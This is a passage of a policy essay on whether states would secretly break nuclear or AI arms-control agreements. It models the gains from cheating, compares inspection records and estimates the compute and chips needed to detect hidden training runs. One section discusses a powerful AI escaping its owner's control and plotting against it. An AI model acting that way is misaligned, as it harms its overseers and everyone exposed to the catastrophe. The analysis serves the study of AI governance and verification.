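Such a system might restrain a middle-sized country, but Perkovich and colleagues point out that the most powerful states do not let others enforce unwelcome interpretations of international law on them. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 73 states had joined by early 2025, has no enforcement mechanism. It is hard to imagine anyone bombing a suspected weapons site in Russia or the United States, and nobody has convincingly answered Schelling on this point.

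### Would the ability to rearm deter cheating?

In New Paradigms Forum's *Is “Weaponless Deterrence” Possible?*, Christopher Ford, a former US nonproliferation official, distinguishes two kinds of ability to rebuild nuclear weapons. One is the latent capability that comes with reactors and nuclear material, which he thinks the world will probably have to live with. The other is a capacity that a government maintains on purpose.

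The American writer Jonathan Schell argued for the deliberate kind in 1984 and called it "weaponless deterrence". As Perkovich and Acton describe his scheme, former nuclear powers would keep fissile material, trained workers and factories ready to produce weapons within weeks. No country would gain by rearming, because its rivals would quickly do the same. Sagan likewise thinks the possibility of rearmament could stabilize a disarmed world as well as endanger it.

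Much depends on timing. Suppose country A starts to rebuild and needs T_A days to finish usable weapons. Country B notices after d days and then needs T_B days of its own. A will have the only nuclear weapons for

M = d + T_B − T_A

days. If both countries need 90 days and B notices after 10, A has a monopoly for 10 days. If A has secretly prepared and needs only 30 days, its monopoly lasts 70. If A announces that it has had finished bombs all along, both d and T_A are zero and the monopoly lasts the full 90 days. B can shorten it by keeping its own factories ready.

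However, ten days is long enough to bomb B's factories. Schell suggested that states could scatter their production plants in an emergency. Perkovich and Acton reply that inspectors would need to know where the plants were, to check that nobody was already making bombs in them. An enemy could use that information to strike before the plants moved. They also worry that a government might start rebuilding during a crisis to show resolve, and that its opponent would feel it had to race. The British defence official Michael Quinlan concluded that it would be safer in the long run for a few states to keep modest arsenals than for states to stand ready to rebuild them.

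Quinlan thought that relying on the fear of rearmament to prevent war assumed "a worldwide and long-sighted wisdom". Sagan answers that a world with many nuclear arsenals needs such wisdom even more, and that a single leader's failure would do less damage in a disarmed world. He is right about the damage on the first day, but in the rearmament race Schelling describes, countries would soon have nuclear weapons again.

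Although Müller criticizes Schelling, he agrees with him about this race. He would accept a capacity to rebuild arsenals quickly as a stage on the way to abolition, but not as its final form. States with this capacity would be tempted to rush through the last step of rebuilding, and countries that had never had nuclear weapons would want the same capacity. He adds that a government that thought it needed this option would probably prefer to keep a few real bombs. Readiness to rebuild therefore reduces the reward for hiding weapons but makes a race more likely once a crisis begins.

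O'Hanlon would accept readiness and write rules for using it. Under his version of abolition, states would dismantle every warhead and keep no stocks of bomb-ready material, but they would retain the right and the expertise to rebuild a modest arsenal. He sets out the rules in his 2010 paper and in Brookings' *The Vision of Nuclear Disarmament* (2010), a chapter of his book on the subject:

- A state could temporarily withdraw and rearm if another party broke the treaty, or if it had strong suspicions that inspectors could not resolve.
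- It could also rearm in response to an advanced, highly lethal biological weapon or an extremely threatening conventional build-up by a major power.
- It would carry the burden of proof. The Security Council would hear its case, and so would a contact group of countries with varied political views, which for the United States might include Brazil and India. Neither body could veto its decision.
- The United States would keep the ability to reassemble a team of weapons experts, perhaps at Los Alamos, and rebuild a modest number of warheads within months. Other countries could do the same.
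- The United States would announce beforehand that, in an extreme case, it would rearm in self-defence even if the Security Council rejected its evidence.

These rules give an honest government a lawful answer to cheating, and so less reason to hide bombs as insurance. Their weakness is that a government can be wrong about whether another country is cheating. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that no longer existed. Under O'Hanlon's rules, a government with equally bad intelligence could rebuild its nuclear arsenal and nobody could legally stop it. Its rivals might then feel threatened and rearm too. O'Hanlon accepts this danger because he thinks countries facing an acute threat would break a stricter treaty anyway.

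George Perkovich, who worked on both Carnegie studies, has become more cautious about abolition. In 2009 he and Acton asked how states could abolish nuclear weapons safely, without addressing whether they should try. In 2025 he and his colleagues concluded that, in conditions like today's, negotiated restraint between nuclear powers offers a better balance of benefits and risks than abolition. They worry that an adversary would secretly rebuild its weapons, but they consider non-nuclear threats the bigger obstacle. For example, Pakistan fears India's growing power, and Russia's elites fear that the West wants to break up their country. Both would want to keep their nuclear weapons even if everyone else were willing to give theirs up. This reasoning is much closer to Waltz's argument than to Schelling's.

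### How past cheating came to light

Iraq belonged to the NPT and was under IAEA inspection while it worked on a bomb in the 1980s. Part of the secret programme operated in buildings next to declared facilities. Inspectors concentrated on the material Iraq had declared and had very limited means of investigating anything else. They learned how close Iraq had come only in 1991, after a US-led coalition defeated it in the Gulf War.

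The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors. The convention forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972, and it took effect in 1975. During the 1970s the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug enterprise. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments had suspicions but little proof until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

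Tens of thousands of people worked on the Soviet program, with only one major disclosure in about fifteen years, so this is strong evidence against relying on whistle-blowers. If only 1,000 of them understood its purpose, that is one disclosure for every 15,000 person-years. At that rate, a conspiracy of 200 people would have about an 88 percent chance of staying secret for a decade, instead of 14 percent. The Soviet Union was an unusually closed society, but other countries would most want to check closed societies.

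South Africa is the encouraging case. It built six bombs while outside the NPT, so it was not breaking a treaty. President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme after taking office in 1989, as the Cold War and the fighting on the country's borders wound down. South Africa dismantled the bombs, joined the NPT in July 1991, and kept the bombs secret until de Klerk told parliament about them in March 1993. He then invited the IAEA to inspect any site. Inspectors interviewed staff, compared the enrichment plant's operating records with the uranium on hand, and found no sign that anything was missing.

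Waltz expected sensible leaders to cheat, but de Klerk's government in South Africa apparently did not. However, South Africa had only one small production plant and wanted its inspectors to succeed. Inspectors in the United States and Russia would have to reconstruct decades of production at many large sites. South Africa also disarmed while other countries kept their weapons, so a hidden bomb would not have given it a monopoly. Perkovich and Acton think it is no accident that the only country to give up an arsenal it had built itself did so in secret, because opposition parties in a democracy could easily attack a government for surrendering the last bomb.

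US intelligence uncovered Russia's breach of the INF Treaty after the treaty's on-site inspections had ended in 2001, as the two sides had originally agreed. American officials say that Russia began testing the banned missile, the 9M729, later that decade. It fired the missile to long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles not meant for use on land, and then to shorter range from a mobile launcher. The United States raised the matter privately in 2013 and publicly in 2014, but Russia went on to deploy the missile. Satellites and radar can observe flight tests, but a state hiding an old bomb does not need to test anything.

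### Which verification systems missed violations?

Baker reviewed the public record of the main nuclear verification systems to see which violations each had missed. He found that the strongest widely used system in each field had no known major failure, while their weaker predecessors had several.

| System | Known major misses | Known successes |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA full safeguards alone | Secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria; weapons research in Yugoslavia; purchases by South Korea | Found that North Korea had processed more plutonium than it declared |
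| IAEA full safeguards with an Additional Protocol | None | Detected undeclared nuclear activities in Iran |
| INF Treaty, START I and New START | None | United States detected Russia's banned missile |
| International network of nuclear test sensors | None | Detected all six North Korean tests |

Inspectors did their job well at declared sites. Baker knows of no state that tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a plant under full safeguards. States that wanted a bomb usually built secret plants instead. He lists several explanations that experts give for why the original rules left a gap for such plants: negotiators assumed that intelligence agencies would find and report them, that most countries could not build them, and that governments would refuse broader inspections.

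The discovery in Iraq changed governments' minds, and the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that lets inspectors visit many more places at 24 hours' notice and, with some exceptions, take environmental samples anywhere in the country. Even so, the agency often takes a long time to reach a conclusion. For 2021, it was still evaluating whether there were undeclared nuclear activities in 60 of the 132 states that had both agreements.

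A clean record is weak evidence that a verification system works if the system has faced few attempts to cheat. Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme with an Additional Protocol in force. Russia's missile is the only serious secret violation that either side alleged under the INF Treaty, START I or New START. A system that catches half of all violations would still have a 50 percent chance of catching a single one. In the example of a disarmed rival, deterrence requires a 63 percent chance of detection, and one success cannot show that inspectors have reached that level. The detection of all six North Korean nuclear tests is better evidence, since a network with a 60 percent chance of detecting each would catch all six less than 5 percent of the time. But North Korea announced its tests, and a state testing in secret would try to muffle the explosions.

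Successful cheating may also be missing from the record. If inspectors had caught four cheating states and six others had kept their secrets, historians would see four attempts and four detections. Baker gives two reasons to think that few such secrets remain. States that want nuclear weapons for deterrence or prestige have reason to reveal them, and new leaders sometimes expose old programmes. The first reason would be weaker under a zero agreement, because a state that revealed its bombs would invite punishment and so would do better to keep them secret until it needed them.

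A ban also leaves much less room for small errors. The usual American standard requires inspectors to detect a militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond and deny the cheater any benefit. Ford argues in The New Atlantis (2010) that a complete nuclear ban would be the hardest test of verification. Müller accepts much the same standard. According to *What if...?*, a summary from the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (HSFK), he thinks abolition would improve security only if others could expose a violation without fail and in time, with grave consequences for the violator.

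Existing agreements differ widely in how closely they let states check one another. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, Alva Myrdal Centre, Uppsala University, 2026) scored the verification rules of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. The score combines the number of verification mechanisms, how much access inspectors get, whether inspections happen automatically, and how many stages of a weapon's life the rules cover. It gives less weight to the inspectors' independence and to provisions for satellites and other national means of monitoring.

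START I scored highest at 58.69, followed by New START at 56.84 and the INF Treaty at 53.74. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. Agreements on high-risk weapons averaged about 14 points more than agreements on low-risk ones, with many exceptions. Wan and colleagues conclude that politics explains the exceptions better than danger does. The United States and the Soviet Union could each demand strict checks from the other because they had similar power and worries, while agreements among many countries tended to have weaker checks even for equally dangerous weapons. Abolition would need at least nine nuclear-armed states with very unequal arsenals to agree.

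The scores measure written rules, and the ranking depends partly on the weights the researchers chose. The Antarctic Treaty gets only 17.35, although it lets observers go anywhere in Antarctica at any time. The INF Treaty's high score counts inspections that had ended years before Russia tested its missile. A score of 54 therefore does not mean that inspectors would catch 54 percent of violations, or three times as many as under a treaty that scores 18.

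The Biological Weapons Convention and the INF Treaty each banned a whole class of weapons, and Moscow secretly broke both. Under the caps in START I and New START, neither side is widely thought to have attempted a massive violation. This fits the theory that bans are more tempting to break, but there are only two cases, and the biological ban had no inspectors.

The Soviet case also comes closest to the monopoly Schelling feared. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969 and destroyed its stocks, so for years the Soviet Union was the only superpower with a biological arsenal. It gained no obvious political advantage. It could not threaten anyone with the weapons without admitting it had them, and the United States could have answered an attack with nuclear weapons. A nuclear zero agreement would remove that option, and no group of nuclear powers has ever tried one.

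## What would a state gain by secretly breaking an AI agreement?

Unlike the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons, a forbidden AI system could be useful to its owner without being revealed. A state could use it to search foreign software for weaknesses or to design weapons, and its rivals might notice only that the state was doing unusually well.

Suppose an agreement caps the compute in any training run, and a state secretly trains a model with far more. As with hidden bombs, cheating is worthwhile if (1 − p)G is greater than pL + c, where p is the chance of being caught in time, G the gain, L the loss if caught and c the cost of cheating. G is much harder to estimate for AI than for bombs, because nobody knows how much a better model would be worth.

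### How much is a lead in AI worth?

A state would gain most if the secret model gave it a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large and lasting enough to impose its will on rivals. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* suggests that an AI that surpassed humans in every intellectual field might get past any cyber defence and disable an enemy's command systems. It might also speed up science and industry enough to shift the balance of power. The same article gives reasons for doubt. Electricity and the internet took years or decades to spread through economies, and the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country's ability to absorb such a technology often matters more than inventing it.

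People who expect a decisive advantage usually expect AI to take over AI research, with each generation of models building the next one faster. A lead of a few months would then matter much more. A developer six months ahead would have a model about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's if capability doubled every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubled every month. These figures are only illustrative, because capability has no agreed unit.

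AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues instead that AI's strategic value increases continuously, while getting the bomb changes a state's position all at once. If so, a small violation of an AI agreement brings only a small gain, unlike secretly building a first few bombs. Both views could be right about different stages of AI development. The gain from cheating might rise gradually until models can do most AI research themselves, and steeply after that.

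A leader deciding whether to cheat wouldn't know when the gains would start to rise steeply, or whether they would at all. Suppose the leader sees a 5 percent chance of a decisive advantage worth 1,000 and otherwise expects an ordinary lead worth 10. The expected gain is 59.5, of which 50 comes from the chance of a decisive advantage. Two governments can therefore disagree about whether cheating is worthwhile only because one puts that chance at 5 percent and the other at zero.

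Opinions also differ on how far ahead the leaders are now. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy in the United States, judge that China is behind in the most general AI models and in the hardware to run them. The technology investor Charles Ferguson, in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026), thinks China's AI industry is approaching parity with America's. These are judgments rather than measurements, and they differ less than they seem to. In late 2026 the best downloadable models are Chinese and are some months behind the best American ones. A gap of months is close to parity if AI spreads through the economy as electricity did, but it could be decisive if AI takes over AI research.

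Rivals have caught up quickly partly because developers sell access to their models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download and that reportedly cost under $6 million to train. Dodge and Hochberg say that DeepSeek almost certainly trained R1 on the outputs of Western models, a practice the owners of those models prohibit. Nvidia, Microsoft and others were offering R1 to customers within days or weeks.

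A secret model would be harder to copy than a public one because outsiders could not query it and train on the answers. They would have to steal the weights or work out the methods themselves. The agreement would also keep honest states at the cap, so even a slow secret project would get further ahead every month, whereas in an open race its rivals would be improving too. A project working at half the normal pace for eighteen months would be nine months of normal progress above the cap. Fast catching up in an open market is therefore weak evidence that a secret lead would disappear as fast.

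A state that cheated would still have to turn its better model into military strength. Ferguson argues that, apart from nuclear weapons, this strength will depend on drone factories, AI and the data centres that run it, combat data for training, and organisations able to use them all. He reports that Chinese manufacturers may make 8 to 15 million drones in 2026, while an American plan aims for 300,000 military drones by 2027. A secret American model could improve drone designs, but the United States would still need factories to build the drones, and new factories are hard to hide.

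### What could the cheater force on a nuclear-armed rival?

A state that hid bombs under an agreement to eliminate nuclear weapons would face rivals with no nuclear weapons. The United States dropped its atomic bombs in 1945, when no other country had any. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* notes that no one has used one since the US monopoly ended. An AI capability agreement, by contrast, would leave every existing nuclear arsenal in place.

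Those arsenals will not disappear soon. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes nuclear-armed states investing in deterrence rather than cooperation. President Macron announced in March 2026 that France would enlarge its arsenal, and China tested a missile in the Pacific in July. A state with a secret AI lead, however large, could not safely invade a nuclear-armed country or demand its surrender.

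Secretly breaking an AI agreement could free a state from nuclear deterrence only if AI made nuclear retaliation unreliable. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) warns of this danger. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment discussed with 80,000 Hours whether AI could end mutual assured destruction. The worry is mainly about weapons that survive today because nobody can find them. Better analysis of sensor data might reveal submarines by the faint wakes and temperature changes they leave in the water, or track missile launchers as they move by road and rail.

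The Modern War Institute article predicts that AI will also help the side that is hiding. Underwater drones could imitate the sound and other traces of a missile submarine, and false images could mislead the systems searching for mobile launchers. Either side's lead might be brief, and neither could easily tell who was ahead.

An attacker would also need near-perfect results. Suppose a rival has 100 nuclear missiles on submarines and mobile launchers, and the attacker has the same chance of destroying each, independently of the others. With a 95 percent chance against each missile, it has less than a 1 percent chance of destroying them all. With 99 percent against each, the chance of destroying them all is about 37 percent, and it reaches 90 percent only with 99.9 percent against each.

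These figures understate the danger if the attacker can disable the whole force at once, for instance by breaking into the network that carries launch orders. But the attacker could not rehearse on the real network, so it would be risking its own cities on a method it had never fully tested. A cautious government would probably not take that risk, but it might if it believed a rival was about to gain the same ability.

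Nuclear weapons therefore limit G without making it small. They protect a country from conquest, but they don't stop a rival from reading its secret messages or overtaking its industries. Most countries have no nuclear weapons and would depend on an ally's promise to use its own.

### What does it cost to go without AI?

A country that limits its AI may give up new medicines, cheaper software and a large export industry, whereas one that gives up its nuclear weapons saves the money it spent on them. Investors expect a great deal from AI. In January 2025 President Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion partnership to build AI infrastructure, although Dodge and Hochberg report that its spending has lagged far behind the announcement. If a cap reduced growth by half a percentage point a year, an economy of $30 trillion would lose $150 billion in the first year, and more each year after that.

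G measures the gain from cheating relative to complying, so it can include anything a state gives up by complying. However, a secret project could recover only some of this. The state could pass off a new alloy or drug as the work of human scientists, but it could not secretly sell the forbidden model to millions of customers. To get most of the money, it would have to use the model openly. The income lost by complying is therefore a stronger reason to refuse to sign, demand a generous cap or withdraw than to cheat in secret. A state that has given up its nuclear weapons has no comparable income to regain by leaving a treaty.

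The commercial industry also makes cheating cheaper. A state with a large AI industry could divert some of the chips, data centres and engineers it already has, whereas a state secretly seeking its first bomb must build a reactor or an enrichment plant. Running 10,000 H100s for 90 days, enough for about 3 × 10^25 operations, takes 21.6 million chip-hours, which would cost about $43 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. Salaries, failed experiments and secrecy would raise the cost several times over, though better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. Even at $1 billion, c would be small for a great power. A country with few chips would have to buy or smuggle them first, and would pay much more.

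### Using a hidden AI while it stays hidden

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a model it had not yet released, Mythos Preview, had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws. Dodge and Hochberg report that the flaws were in every major operating system and web browser, and that the oldest had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to the model. A government with such a model could have said nothing and used the flaws for spying.

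A state that wants to use a hidden bomb for coercion has to reveal it, or at least hint at it. But spying works best when the victim doesn't know about it, and a victim who discovers an intrusion may not be able to tell that a forbidden AI was involved. Legal models are useful for spying too. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used one of its products to carry out 80 to 90 percent of a campaign against about thirty organisations. Only about four of the intrusions succeeded. The temptation to cheat depends on how much more a forbidden model could do than a legal one, and on how much it would outdo the defenders' own AI.

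A cheater who gets caught can also keep much of what the AI has already produced. Inspectors might shut down its data centre and delete the weights, but they could not make its government forget stolen documents or a weapon design. If the cheater expects to keep benefits worth k even when others catch it, the loss from being caught falls from L to L − k. The chance of detection at which cheating stops paying becomes

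p* = (G − c)/(G + L − k)

With G = 100, L = 50 and c = 5, as in the example of a disarmed nuclear rival, inspectors need a 63 percent chance of catching the cheater in time. If k is 20, they need a 73 percent chance. Early discovery matters more for AI than for bombs because k grows for as long as the secret project runs, whereas a bomb gives its owner no benefit while it stays hidden.

### What if the AI harms its owner?

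Developers don't yet know how to make sure a very capable AI does what they want, a difficulty called the alignment problem. The Modern War Institute article points out that nuclear weapons pose no equivalent problem. A bomb can explode by accident, but it can't form plans against its owner. A state that secretly trained a powerful AI might lose control of it, and the damage might spread to everyone.

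Let q be the chance that a secret project ends in catastrophe for its owner if nobody stops it, and let D be what the owner would then lose. Assume that if others catch the project in time, they stop it before it can do this harm. Cheating now pays if

(1 − p)[(1 − q)G − qD] > pL + c

When nobody catches the project, the cheater gains G with probability 1 − q and loses D with probability q. Setting the two sides equal and solving for q gives the level of danger at which cheating stops paying:

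q* = [G − (pL + c)/(1 − p)]/(G + D)

The table uses the same numbers as before, G = 100, L = 50 and c = 5.

| Loss in a catastrophe (D) | q* if p = 0 | q* if p = 30% | q* if p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48% | 36% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 8.6% | 6.5% | 3.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.94% | 0.71% | 0.40% |

If a catastrophe would do ten times as much harm as success would do good, and inspectors have a 30 percent chance of catching the project in time, a leader who thinks the chance of catastrophe is above 6.5 percent should not cheat. The risks of detection and catastrophe reinforce each other. Under these assumptions, detection alone would deter cheating only if its chance were at least 63 percent, but a 50 percent chance would deter a leader who also saw a 4 percent chance of a catastrophe that size.

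The leader's decision depends on the leader's own estimate of q. If the true danger is 20 percent and the leader thinks it is 1 percent, the leader will cheat in most of the cases in the table. Evidence is unlikely to establish q in time, because nobody can safely run a hundred superintelligent systems to see how many escape control. According to Ferguson, Anthropic worried in June 2026 that its models might be approaching unmanageable self-improvement and called for a pause, which Ferguson thinks would be unwise. A leader who wants to go ahead will find qualified people who think the danger is low, including some of those running the secret project.

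The least worried government is the most likely to cheat, so the average government's beliefs offer little protection. If ten governments could each build such a system, and each independently had a 10 percent chance of judging it safe enough, there would be a 65 percent chance that at least one would judge it safe enough. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and his colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. A ruler who expects to be overthrown anyway also has less to lose, so D is smaller for the weak and frightened states that Waltz thought would want a bomb.

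Secrecy may raise the true q, because a secret project has fewer people to check its work and a reason to hurry before someone discovers it. Leaders who understand this have one more reason not to start one.

### Why states might race toward a shared catastrophe

So far, the cheater has compared its secret project with a world in which everyone else keeps the agreement. In the May 2026 draft of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance scholar David Tan asks what happens if each side expects the other to go ahead anyway. Two states are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work humans can. The first to deploy it pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and produces a value V, of which the other state gets a share S. With probability 1 − π it causes a catastrophe that costs each state D. The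 payoffs are

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected damage from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines because coming second gives no protection from the leader's mistake, so a state comparing the two can ignore it. Tan assumes that S is close to zero, since he expects the winner to dominate the loser militarily and economically. If S is zero, leading is better than following whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

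If π = 0.5, I = 10, V = 100 and D = 200, the leader expects −60 and the follower −100, so each state would rather deploy first even though it expects a loss. Leading is better than following if V is above 20, but the leader expects a gain only if V is above 220. Tan calls the range between these values, where states race at an expected loss, the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens this range. If D doubles to 400, the upper limit rises to 420 and the lower one stays at 20.

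Each state has more reason to hurry if it thinks its engineers are more careful than its rival's. Suppose a state believes its own system has a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 percent. It now expects −120 from coming second, so the advantage of leading rises from 40 to 60. The extra 20 grows with D, so the states that most fear a catastrophe can have the strongest reason to hurry.

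Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. A country that does not strike first normally survives, so striking first becomes less attractive as nuclear war becomes more destructive. In the AGI race he describes, a state that holds back is no safer, because the other state deploys instead.

The result depends heavily on that last assumption. If neither state deploys, both get zero, which is better than −60. Let r be the chance that the rival will deploy if this state waits. Waiting is worth −100r in the example, so deploying is better only if r is above 60 percent. The size of the catastrophe matters again once a state thinks its restraint might prevent it. If D is 400, deploying is better only if r is above 80 percent.

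This is the same assurance game that frightened governments face over hidden bombs. Tan cites a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AI outweighs the advantage of being first. He says his result differs because his players are already racing, while theirs choose before the race begins. He concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. But a pause that each side could check would lower r, and in this example restraint requires only a low enough r.

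Checking can also backfire. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm the race at first. If inspectors report that a rival is years from being able to deploy AGI, a state can take its time over safety. If they later report that the rival is nearly ready, the state that is behind may rush out an unsafe system before it loses everything. The inspectors' reports would have moved the estimate of r from near zero to near one. A report that a rival has broken a cap could cause the same rush even if the violation was small, unless honest states could see how far the cheater had got.

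Panda and his co-author McKeon see a related danger in worst-case planning. Nuclear planners in Washington never stopped fearing a Soviet first strike, and Panda and McKeon find that fears of an adversary crossing a key threshold first now play a similar role in debates about AI. A government that always assumes the worst sets r close to one whatever its inspectors find, and then behaves as Tan predicts.

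Tan's remedy for the final sprint is to promise the loser a share of the winnings. With the numbers above, a share of about 48 percent would eliminate the suicide region. But this matters most when the winner will have a decisive advantage, and the winner could then break the promise without fear of punishment. Sharing smaller benefits earlier, while neither side can dominate the other, would be easier to enforce.

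### Is it a mistake to treat AI like a weapon?

Scholars have leaned heavily on nuclear history to think about governing AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 academic works that do so. Dodge and Hochberg think the whole approach is a "category error". Arms control counts weapons and caps them, they argue, but AI is a general-purpose technology, and countries compete in it by building up chips, factories, engineers and electricity. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and help with a fraudulent email campaign at noon, and an inspector would see no change in what the country owns. (Anthropic's model Claude wrote most of the section that contains this argument, as Dodge and Hochberg disclose.)

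Dodge and Hochberg are right that inspectors could not enforce a rule about how people use a model by counting anything. A cap on training compute is different because it applies whatever the model is for. They reply that nobody can inspect or cap computing time either. Yet they want the United States to deny China advanced chips through strict export controls, which also depend on knowing where chips go. They describe leaks in the present controls, such as a Singapore case over servers with restricted Nvidia chips and at least eleven Chinese entities that sought access to such chips through cloud services. Those leaks are a problem for export controls as well as for a compute cap. Export controls don't need China's consent, but they also give China no reason to limit itself.

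Dodge and Hochberg also expect China to sign an agreement in order to slow the United States down, and then to cheat. American companies would obey because courts would make them. In the inequality, p and L are therefore higher for an open society than for a closed one, so the two sides are not equally tempted to cheat on the same agreement. The secret Soviet biological programme supports this argument, but the record of START I and New START supports it less. Dodge and Hochberg assume that China would intend to cheat, but its temptation to do so would depend on the inspection rules and on what it expected the United States to do.

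Ferguson objects that a pause would need everyone to comply, and that Russia, India, North Korea, Israel and private companies are all pursuing very advanced AI. His own account of military power makes the need for full compliance less of an obstacle. He thinks being an AI superpower will take investments on the scale of the Cold War nuclear programmes, and that only the United States and China are likely to manage it. If so, at least while frontier training stays expensive, a smaller country would gain much less from breaking a cap than either of them would, and far less than it would gain from a single hidden bomb.

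In a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, the political scientist Christopher David LaRoche and Ankit Panda make a different criticism, writing that nuclear weapons offer "no comparable analog to the public release" of a powerful technology that anyone can use and improve. AI companies release new models to the public every few weeks, whereas no government has ever offered nuclear bombs for sale. Everyone can soon do what a legal model can do, so a state that cheats gains only from what its secret model can do beyond that. Frequent releases therefore reduce the value of a secret lead, but they also spread dangerous abilities to people not bound by the agreement.

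*The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026), a podcast conversation, argues that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks. A government that cannot say what its own companies are training can hardly promise other governments that nobody is exceeding a cap.

An AI company might also cheat on its own. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons with the power of a few chief executives to release AI models that could eventually harm millions of people. A chief executive who secretly exceeded a cap would be thinking about profits and the fine for breaking the law, not the balance of power. The gain could be worth billions of dollars to the company even if it was worth little to the country, and the government might learn of the violation only when another state's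 inspectors did.

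## Could a secret AI project be found?

A government can hide a bomb's worth of plutonium by putting it somewhere safe and leaving it there. The metal takes up about half a litre, uses no electricity, and will still be usable decades later. A secret AI project has to run thousands of chips day and night for months. It needs a building to hold them, a large power supply and cooling equipment, all of which inspectors can look for.

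### What a large training run needs

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates what a secret project would need to train a model using 10^27 operations. The largest training runs so far have probably used more than 10^26, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Parshall allows the project two years, because a run that takes too long gets overtaken by one that starts later with better chips and methods. The longest run worth starting lasts

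T = 1/(g_H + g_S + g_I)

years, where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of computing power per dollar, of efficiency and of spending. If an agreement had slowed all three, they might add up to about 0.49, which makes T about 740 days. At today's rates T is only about four and a half months.

An H100 can perform 1.979 × 10^15 operations a second in a low-precision form of arithmetic. If it reaches 40 percent of that speed in practice and runs for 740 days, the number of chips required is

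10^27 / (1.979 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 740 × 86,400) ≈ 20,000

In the more precise arithmetic at which an H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, the project would need nearly 40,000.

Each chip draws about 1.6 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling. Twenty thousand of them draw 32 megawatts, as much as 26,000 American homes. The chips would take up at least 4,000 square metres and the cooling equipment another 1,000. A project that tried to finish in four and a half months would need more than 100,000 chips and about 170 megawatts. These figures cover one successful run by people who already know how to do it. The experiments needed to learn how would take more chips or more time.

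### Who has the world's AI chips?

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the inspectors' work into three tasks: making sure that declared data centres follow the rules, that every new chip goes to a declared data centre, and that nobody has a hidden stock of older chips.

New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory and check that it reached its intended destination. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) also think that tracking chips is more reliable than searching for secret data centres.

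Older chips are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI has used public sources to work out who owns the world's stock of chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten summarise the results.

| Owner | Chips (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Traced to a particular company | 15.7 | 78% |
| In China, company not identified | 1.12 | 6% |
| Smaller companies and unknown owners | 3.36 | 17% |
| Total | 20.2 | 100% |

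The total is probably in H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million of those by the end of 2025. A chip's location may be unknown even when its owner is known. Epoch AI has traced only 15 percent of the stock, or about 3 million, to specific buildings. However, it looked only for large facilities and had no right to enter them. Inspectors with company records and access to the sites would locate many more.

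Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for fifty secret projects of 20,000 chips each. Estimates of American or Russian fissile material are uncertain by several hundred bombs' worth. Neither count alone is precise enough to rule out a violation.

Hidden chips are less useful than hidden plutonium, though. The million missing chips are scattered among many owners, and someone would have to gather and run 20,000 of them. Chips also break down, and each new generation makes the old ones less competitive, while plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years. If inspectors tracked every new chip and training methods stayed the same, the stock hidden before the agreement would slowly stop mattering.

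### How large must a data centre be before satellites can find it?

Satellites recognise a data centre mainly by its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten compare three sizes.

| H100-equivalents | Power, before cooling | What a satellite can see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building this small |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
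| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

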